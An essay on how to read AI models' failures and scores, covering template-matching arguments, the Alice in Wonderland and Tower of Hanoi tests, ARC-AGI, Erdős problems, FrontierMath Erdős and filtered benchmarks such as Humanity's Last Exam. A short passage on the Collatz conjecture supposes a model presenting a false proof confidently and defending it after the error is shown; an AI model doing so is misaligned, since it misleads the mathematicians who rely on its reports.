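Sotala thinks many of the failures happen because the models apply a familiar pattern where it doesn't fit. He quotes Thane Ruthenis, another forum writer, who says that people build a detailed picture of the actual problem and adjust it until it fits, while language models look up the most similar problem in a vast stock of templates and fill in some details. More training gives the models more templates, so the closest one is usually a better match.

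Ruthenis concedes that a model with enough templates would be as reliable as a person, but he objects that this approach looks "ruinously computationally inefficient". He compares it to filling in a curved outline with paper shapes instead of a pencil. Enough shapes can match the outline as closely as anyone likes, but complicated outlines need far more of them.

This is again the difference between a universal problem solver and an efficiently universal one. Whether relying on templates is ruinously inefficient depends on how much each template covers. Suppose a type of problem has six details that can each take ten values, so that it has a million versions. If each template handles 100 versions, a model needs 10,000 templates, and two more such details raise the number to a million. A single general rule would cover every version. But templates can be more or less general, and one that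 covers every version is a rule. Ruthenis doesn't measure how general the templates are, so the claim of inefficiency remains a conjecture. His guess that the method might stop yielding improvements at about the level of GPT-4 now looks wrong.

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that language models can solve only problems whose solutions appeared in their training data, and problems very similar to those. On this view, models seem to generalise further only because people have a poor idea of what the training data contain. Ruthenis rejects the common defence that people have uneven abilities too, because a model can be excellent at one task and bad at another so similar that any person who can do the first can do the second.

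Some of Sotala's readers disputed this picture of people. One wrote that students who have learned to solve a puzzle often seem not to apply what they learned when the puzzle has new names and a new appearance. Another described the research on transferring knowledge between subjects as dismal reading. Someone replied that schools may be at fault rather than brains. Another commenter, who wrote *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, added that people would hardly notice the areas in which human intelligence fails badly, which makes the comparison lopsided.

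A different reply is that the inefficiency may not matter. As with the sorting machines, a wasteful method is good enough if it outperforms people at an affordable price. One reader suggested that an AI system could make elementary mistakes outside its training and still be superhuman at many of the tasks it was trained for, especially if it could find its own weak areas and build training material for them. The system would then add templates without human help, though the process would still be wasteful.

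### Changing the numbers and nothing else

On the template view, a model relies on stored cases, so small changes that leave a problem equally difficult should sometimes change its score a lot. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested this with the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

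They used numbers up to seven, which allows at most 49 families, and one rule gives the right answer for all of them. They chose four variations from these and asked each model every one at least 30 times with each of three kinds of prompt. The first kind encouraged careful thinking, the second asked only for a particular answer format, and the third allowed nothing but the final number. Only the third restricted how much the model could write.

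A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered each variation 60 times. It was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another, and the pattern was much the same with all three kinds of prompt. Chance can't explain such a large difference, since a solver with an even chance of being right on each attempt would get all 60 wrong in only about one of every billion billion sets of 60.

A tester who asked about only one family could therefore have concluded that GPT-4 always solves this problem or that it never does. More attempts would not have corrected the mistake, because when a model is right 5% of the time, the most common answer from many attempts will usually be wrong. Such consistent errors are not the random slips that Douglas and Bricken proposed.

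Nezhurina and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the same families to find out which part of the task went wrong:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, and a solver needs only a basic grasp of family relations.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which requires choosing and doing an addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, the same number as in the original problem, and a solver has to realise that Alice is a girl.

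The models answered all of these questions without large swings in accuracy. They could parse the sentences, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, so they had trouble combining these steps to work out whose sister she is.

A lucky shortcut could explain some of the unevenness. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, so a solver that just repeats the number of brothers gives the right answer. The same shortcut fails if she has four brothers. The failures would still be evidence against the models, since a solver that understood the problem would not need the shortcut. But a perfect score on one variation can be as misleading as a zero on another.

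Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did clearly better on average than ordinary language models, but their scores still varied widely across the study's versions of the problem. All of these models had come out by early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, went from zero to strong performance on all the variations after training on problems of this type. That supports Sotala's view that any particular failure is easy to remove, and his warning that a later success on the same problem may show little about how a model copes with different ones.

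Their method has an advantage over most tests in this debate because every variation needs the same single addition, so neither difficulty nor the length of the solution can explain the difference in scores. Nezhurina and colleagues contrast this with the best-known test of reasoning models, where adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the puzzle harder but also lengthens its solution.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

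That test came from Apple, where Shojaee and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately reasoning models solved several puzzles as the puzzles grew. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, summarises the Tower of Hanoi results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. Claude succeeded in fewer than 80% of its attempts with seven disks and almost none with eight, and o3-mini at its high setting did no better. Marcus considers this devastating because a patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, beginners in computer science routinely write programs for it, and Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957.

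Marcus thinks the results support an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He also warns that a tester who sees a model succeed with four disks can wrongly conclude that it has found a general solution. By contrast, the program that Schmidhuber's OOPS found was general.

An accumulation of random errors doesn't explain the collapse well. Seven disks take 127 moves and eight take 255. If a model solves seven disks 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets each move right about 99.8% of the time. It should then solve eight disks about 64% of the time, far above the result that Marcus describes. Either errors become more frequent as the solution gets longer, or the model does something different on the larger puzzle.

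Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that in a further experiment the researchers gave the models the solution algorithm, so that they only had to follow its steps, and this didn't improve their performance at all. The models therefore probably had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. They may well have known the algorithm already, since, as Marcus notes, code for the puzzle is freely available on the web.

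The models may have failed because they ran out of room to write the answer. If a move takes about ten tokens, a complete list needs about 2,500 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 330,000 for fifteen. One of Sotala's readers estimated in April 2025 that reasoning models had not yet produced chains of reasoning longer than 30,000 to 70,000 tokens. On those figures, no model of the time could have written out the solution for fifteen disks, so we could learn nothing about its reasoning from a score of zero there. But Claude's accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where the solution would have fit many times over, so lack of room is a weak explanation for that failure.

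Another objection, which Marcus regards as the paper's weak spot, is that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answers that people built computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that a general AI should combine that reliability with human adaptability. He also says that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of it shouldn't fail for that reason. This is a reasonable standard for a product, but if the claim is that models reason worse than people, they should be compared with people who have to list every move for eight disks in text without a mistake. Mirzadeh bases the paper's argument on the models' written reasoning, which he doesn't find logical, and says the argument was never that people have no limits.

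Some readers of Marcus's article soon reported successes. One got a correct solution and working code for eight disks from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another said that a model had solved nine disks and animated the solution, but only outside peak hours. These are single, unchecked reports, and writing a program is an easier task than listing hundreds of moves. Marcus accepts that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses with code, but says that even this isn't reliable.

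### ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles give a longer record. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes them as a test of spatial reasoning with grids. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive environments. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people solve all of them, though this doesn't necessarily mean that every person could solve every one.

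| Time | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, low setting | ARC-AGI-1 | 75%, at $200 a task |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 98%, at $0.52 a task |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

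The figures for o3 come from ARC-AGI data cited by one of Sotala's readers, and those for Gemini come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Together they show how much a verdict can depend on the budget. The cost of each solved task fell by a factor of 500, from about $267 with o3 to 53 cents with Gemini. At the end of 2024, a tester with $200 to spend on each task would have found that a model could solve most of these puzzles. A tester with a dollar a task would probably have found that models failed on most of them, since the far cheaper o3-mini solved between 11% and 35%, according to the same reader.

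The ARC-AGI-3 results support both sides of the argument about templates. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, yet its preview version scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's original report. The 98% was therefore not proof of general skill at unfamiliar visual puzzles. Sotala and Ruthenis would expect this pattern of excellent results on a well-known test and almost complete failure on a related one that people can solve.

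But only four months after the release of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5*, and in early September it reported 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It doesn't publish the test puzzles in full, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Developers may still have trained their models on similar puzzles, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise comes from such practice and how much from a broader ability to learn new rules. The near-zero score at release accurately measured the models of that spring, but it was very weak evidence of what language models could ever do.

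The two September scores are for the same model on the same day. A harness is the program around a model that passes it each puzzle, keeps the record of earlier steps and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every developer's models, so the foundation uses it to compare them. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context window. With those features, GPT-6 Astra missed 0.1% of the points, down from 37.3%.

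Almost all of the model's apparent remaining failures therefore disappeared when a different program managed its memory. The 99.9% score is the relevant figure for whether Astra can solve these puzzles with OpenAI's tools, but it is less suitable for comparing Astra with rivals, which had no such help. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

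### Failures that lasted longer

Outside such tests, progress has been less even. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, one of Sotala's readers found that its ordinary version still lost at noughts and crosses in the familiar way, while the version that reasons before answering blocked the trick and beat him. Another reader had found the newer models worse at chess. OpenAI's o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within six moves and o3 after 16, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces. Sotala asked Claude Opus 4 whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences, and it repeatedly reported that messages of fewer than ten sentences broke the rule.

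*4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (October 2025), a forum essay, states a version of the sceptical position that is consistent with all the models' successes. The next generation of models may fix any given failure, but failures of the same kind remain. The essay's examples include counting the letter r in "strawberry" and answering altered versions of well-known riddles. A person can answer such a question in about a minute, yet every new model failed some trick question of this kind, even as models completed ever longer tasks. Giving them time to think, or having several check each other's work, didn't reliably help.

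If that is right, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it, and success on long tasks doesn't guarantee success on short ones. But people found these riddles by looking for failures, as they did with the examples on Sotala's list, so the riddles don't show whether a model now fails on one simple question in ten or one in ten thousand. The essay is also a year old, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra still fails on such riddles.

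People routinely answer emails and find their way around clunky office software. According to Kirgis, models couldn't really do these tasks until the months before March 2026. By that March they could, but so slowly that he would still rather do the work himself. He adds that the slowness might not matter if the model is cheap, doesn't get completely stuck and can run for six hours. A tester who stopped the model after the few minutes a person needs would record a failure.

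## Judging failures on unsolved mathematical problems

A tester can compare a model's score on sliding puzzles or office work with what people manage, but for a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, the main guide to difficulty is who has tried it and how hard they tried. Much of the evidence about AI systems and unsolved problems comes from questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The same kind of system can look strong or weak on these questions, depending on which ones people count.

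### What "open" means in the Erdős database

Erdős posed problems in his papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who later helped choose Epoch AI's unsolved problems, began collecting them on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

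According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the label "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. It doesn't mean that anybody tried to solve the problem. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought that Erdős problem 339 looked too straightforward to be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and a colleague then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports. That Christmas two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved problem 333. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

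The problems that really are unsolved also vary widely in difficulty and in how much effort people have put into them. Some are resistant, meaning many mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them, while others are neglected. A solution to an obscure Erdős problem is rarely worth submitting to a journal, so experts have little reason to look for one. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a tedious job that people don't want.

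The selection argument can excuse a failure on a problem that has resisted attempts to solve it, but not on one that has received little attention, and the proportion of each among the open problems changes over time. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure questions and leave a core of difficult ones. The number of solved problems rose from 483 in early 2026 to 565 in August. If the newly solved problems were mostly the easier ones, an unchanged model would solve a smaller share of the open list in August than in January.

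### Seven hundred problems and four new answers

Feng and colleagues tested an agent called Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems the database listed as open in early December 2025. An AI checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these down to 27 for specialists to examine closely.

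The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the other 13, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found, and four were solutions it had worked out itself that later turned out to be in the literature already. The last four seemed to be new, though two of these settled only part of a problem.

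| What is counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answers, among those graded | 63 of 200 | 31.5% |
| Correct answers to the intended question, among those graded | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| Correct answers to the intended question, among all problems | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new answers, among all problems | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |

All four rows describe the same week of work by the same system, and none is quite a success rate on unsolved problems. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions, and nobody knows how many of the other 687 do. The mathematicians didn't grade the 488 answers the AI checker rejected, so a few of those may have been right.

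The 50 misdirected answers mostly came from faulty or ambiguous wording. In some cases the website or Erdős had left something out, and often Aletheia hadn't been told which definitions the site uses. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then discovered that the printed version was not what he had intended. A tester who marks such an answer as a failure learns very little about the system's mathematical ability.

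Checking the literature took longer than checking the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as people found earlier work. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper, and that the right expert could easily have answered all 13 questions, with one possible exception. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty".

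This conclusion covers only the problems that Aletheia solved. Aletheia's failures are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many easy problems the list contained. It found most of them if there were only 20, but missed nearly all if there were 200. It certainly missed some, because by the time Feng and colleagues published, other people had used language models to answer six more questions from the same list, four of them with arguments that closely followed earlier human work.

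The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Barreto and Price, who found several of the new solutions, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some failures on open problems come from telling the model that the problem is open.

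Other records from that winter give similar rates. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems. Tao thought at the time that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach.

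That changed within months. In May 2026 a second Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom later found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Also in May, OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous and resistant problem. Bloom counts it among the results that mark a watershed, together with the solutions to problems 146 and 183, which OpenAI announced on 1 August.

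### Successes without a denominator

OpenAI's August announcement contained ten results by its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each one. Astra's success rate would be 50% if OpenAI tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000.

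Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, says that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four:

1. People announce successes and not failures. This is reporting bias, and it hides the success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
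3. They don't make clear how much help mathematicians gave the system, for example through the prompts.
4. Part or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth to these, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Without such comparisons, we can't tell when models first became able to prove these results, or which model is best at proving them.

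The August results show several of these faults. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* pointed out that OpenAI gave a computing cost of around $2,000 but left out the cost of the unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI also said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, but experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

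In October OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had posed to an unreleased model, about 4,000, when it published 722 of the model's manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, divide 372 by 4,000 to get a rate of about 9%, and contrast this with the 45% from OpenAI's earlier announcement. They also report that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372, which would be about 230 problems, or 6% of the total.

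But neither percentage is a reliable success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that don't appear. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong. Only 42% of the results come with a complete formal proof that a computer can check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The rate also depends on which 4,000 problems the company chose, since a list of neglected questions would give a higher figure than a list of famous ones.

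### Sixty-eight hard problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI designed its own test of Erdős problems to avoid most of these faults. It asked Bloom to choose from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, and he picked those he considered the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty. He estimates in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

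The test contains 68 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A model must prove the conjecture or its negation, and it passes only if a separate program confirms that the proof is valid, adds no assumptions, and proves exactly the right statement. The models work without internet access or human help, but they have mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

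Adamczewski and Bloom report in their first results that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200, it would probably have scored zero, the same as the other four, and the scores wouldn't have shown that it was better. A larger budget would have raised its score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit therefore cost about $550. Within that amount, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, at a cost of $405, but Epoch AI excluded it from the score. Astra's score for the same run is therefore 3% with a limit of $300 and 4% with a limit of $550.

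The correction isn't perfect, because Astra was shown its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly. When it had actually spent $300, its display still showed about $140 left. A model shown the true limit might have worked differently.

Epoch AI then let Astra try most of the conjectures again, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts it resolved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
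|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

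Problem 548, which Erdős and Vera Sós posed in 1962, is to find how many connections guarantee that a network contains every branching pattern of a given size. Many mathematicians had proved special cases. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof of the full conjecture "surprisingly short and elegant". A problem can therefore have a short solution even if experts have failed to find one for six decades.

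The five solved problems account for 20 attempts, 14 of them successful. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. This is partly true by definition, because a conjecture with even one success would have been counted as solved. The clustering of the successes is more informative. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7%, the chance of Astra solving a particular conjecture six times out of six would be one in several million. So some of the conjectures are much harder for Astra than others, although one expert chose them all because they looked hard.

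A few failures on a single conjecture still prove little. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, as its record on problem 548 might suggest, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may be able to solve some of the 56 at the same budget, but finding out which ones would be expensive. The first run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five.

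Epoch AI suggests that if a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker. This inference is reasonable for problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time for less than $300. It is not reasonable for problem 548, because a model exactly as good as Astra would fail most attempts at it, and Astra's one success cost more than the official limit.

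A model can also fail this test because it can't formalise its proof in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but the formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A model that found such an argument would probably run out of money while formalising it and score zero, just like a model with no ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

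### Seventeen solutions by late October

Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists every solution found, whether or not AI was involved. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. This total combines Epoch AI's official runs, its additional attempts, and the work of outsiders with unknown budgets, so it isn't a score for any single system.

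The later solutions make the September failures easier to interpret. Of Astra's 66 official failures, 15 were on conjectures that somebody has since resolved, as were 17 of the 68 failures by each of the other four models. Those conjectures can be settled, so the models failed on them because they lacked some ability, because $300 wasn't enough, or because they had to write the proof in Lean. Nobody has yet shown that the other 51 can be settled. One or more of them might be impossible to settle with the axioms that Lean uses, in which case every system will always fail on them.

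As solutions spread, they will enter the training data of new models. This hasn't affected any result so far, because the training data of every model that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October ended in June or earlier. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training data ended, and to compare all models on the rest. This would make the comparison fair but lower the scores. If Epoch AI removed all 17 solved conjectures, the same Astra model would score 0 out of 51 instead of 2 out of 68.

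### Two biases in opposite directions

Bloom chose about a tenth of the 652 open problems for their apparent difficulty and importance, which probably lowered Astra's score. Many of the others are obscure questions of the kind that weaker models had already been answering. Reporting bias, by contrast, makes Astra look more successful. Someone who had read only OpenAI's August announcement would know of ten successes by Astra and no specific failures.

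The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different things. Epoch AI's 3% is accurate for a particular list, budget and set-up, and is misleading only when people apply it to mathematics in general. The ten August results show that Astra can solve certain problems, and hidden failures wouldn't change that. But without knowing about those failures, we can't tell from the results how often Astra succeeds or how much a success costs once failed attempts are included.

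Epoch AI describes AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". If so, we should expect Astra to fail on another open problem. A reader who knows only about the ten successes will be surprised by that failure and may wrongly conclude that OpenAI exaggerated, while one who knows only the 3% figure may wrongly take it as proof that AI can't do research mathematics.

Critics can also create reporting bias with lists of surprising mistakes, such as Sotala's. Feng and colleagues avoided both kinds of bias by reporting how many of the graded answers were right and how many were wrong. They emphasised these figures on Tao's advice.

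### If a model fails to prove the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is one of the most famous open problems with a simple statement. It says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture for decades.

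Suppose a tester gives a model this problem with $300 and 72 hours, and the model finds no proof. The failure doesn't show that the model is worse than mathematicians, who have failed with far more time, or worse than its rivals, which would almost certainly fail too. It also doesn't show that the model could never find an answer, since even blind search would eventually reach any proof or disproof that is possible in Lean.

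The failure is also weak evidence of how the model would do on other open problems. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, problem 242 in the database, is almost as easy to state. It is the claim that, for every whole number n greater than 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. All five models failed on it in Epoch AI's first run. A tester who had used only this problem would not have learned that one of the models could disprove a conjecture from 1931.

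Failure to settle the Collatz conjecture counts against a bold enough claim about a system. Suppose a developer says its system has an even chance of settling the conjecture within the budget, and an observer gives this claim a 10% chance of being true. If the system would have practically no chance were the claim false, one failure should lower the observer's confidence in the claim to about 5%.

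The tester can learn more by reading what the model wrote. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told Scientific American in early 2026 that models give a confident-sounding solution about 90% of the time. If a model presents a false proof of the Collatz conjecture and defends it after someone points out the error, that is good evidence that its other proofs need checking. If it makes a mistake in the Collatz sequence that starts from 7, it has failed at an easy task, and the difficulty of the conjecture doesn't explain the failure.

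The model may also have achieved something that earns no marks. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a model that proves that one of the 68 conjectures would imply the Collatz conjecture. Epoch AI's test would count this as a failure, although mathematicians would often regard it as the definitive result on the Erdős problem, because any proof of that conjecture would also prove Collatz.

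## Judging scores on benchmarks built from problems that models failed

The Erdős problems had no answer key because nobody had solved them. Many popular AI tests instead use questions whose writers know the answers. To build one kind of test, called a filtered benchmark, its makers collect such questions, give them to current models, and throw out the ones that the models answer correctly.

A model used to filter out the questions it can answer scores close to zero on the finished test, however able it is, and a weaker model can outrank it. Suppose model A can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and model B can answer only 300. If the makers filter with A, they keep the 100 questions that A missed. If B can answer 10 of those, it scores 10% and beats A, which can answer three times as many of the original questions.

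In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, the language researcher Sam Bowman points out that any person who ever makes a mistake would score 0% on a test built only from their mistakes. He concludes that an absolute score on such a test is meaningless as a measure of performance.

### Eighteen models as filters

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects by filtering the same four collections of questions separately with each of 18 language models. Two collections contain questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

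A program did the filtering. It trained many simple classifiers on random portions of a separate training set, using the filter model's internal representation of each question. It removed every test question that enough of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few easy questions were left. Bowman and his colleagues then tested all 18 models on each filtered collection.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, one of the sentence collections. The same models were tested on a version filtered with the strongest model, and none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%.

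The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. When the filter and the tested model were built from the same pretrained network, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be chance, because a few questions can change the order of models that all score between 35% and 45%. On the common-sense questions, where filtering lowered scores less, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

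A third effect of stronger filtering was that people agreed less about how to label the remaining questions, so comparisons between models came to depend on disputed ones. Five people had labelled each test question in the sentence collections, and at least three had to agree. A disputed question may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study doesn't establish which.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote in three rounds to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the last two rounds, scored much worse than random guessing on the questions from those rounds.

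The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the exact figures don't apply to today's systems. But later benchmarks select questions in much the same way.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known of them is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly a thousand experts wrote the questions, and the organisers offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for the best ones. Contributors tried each text question on six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. They tried questions with pictures on only the first four. A short-answer question qualified if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question if at most one got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

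The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Some attempts were presumably reworked versions of the same question, so these numbers don't give a success rate. They do suggest that the models could answer a large share of the questions the experts first tried, and none of those correct answers count towards a score on the finished exam.

| Model | Used as a filter | First score |
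|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |

The filter models scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next and because of the exception for multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are therefore not strong evidence of progress.

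Grok 2 was not used to filter the questions and still scored only 3%, so the questions were hard for other models of that generation too. The gap between o3-mini and o1 is less reliable. On text questions alone, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, but the organisers had removed nearly every question that o1 could answer and had not done the same for o3-mini.

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design", yet they also present them as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. A Texas A&M (2026) article goes further and says that the exam highlights "how far AI systems still have to go". The score can't measure that distance, because the exam excludes questions that the models could already answer. No person would score 100% either. Few experts could answer both the sample question about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports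 and the one about the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew.

### Why faulty questions accumulate

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Keeping only the questions that the models were marked wrong on leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as a question's author. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If later models solve another 150 of the sound questions, 40 sound and 50 faulty ones remain, so more than half of the apparent failures are errors in the key.

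Reviewers with graduate degrees read every question submitted to Humanity's Last Exam, but they didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers also invited error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

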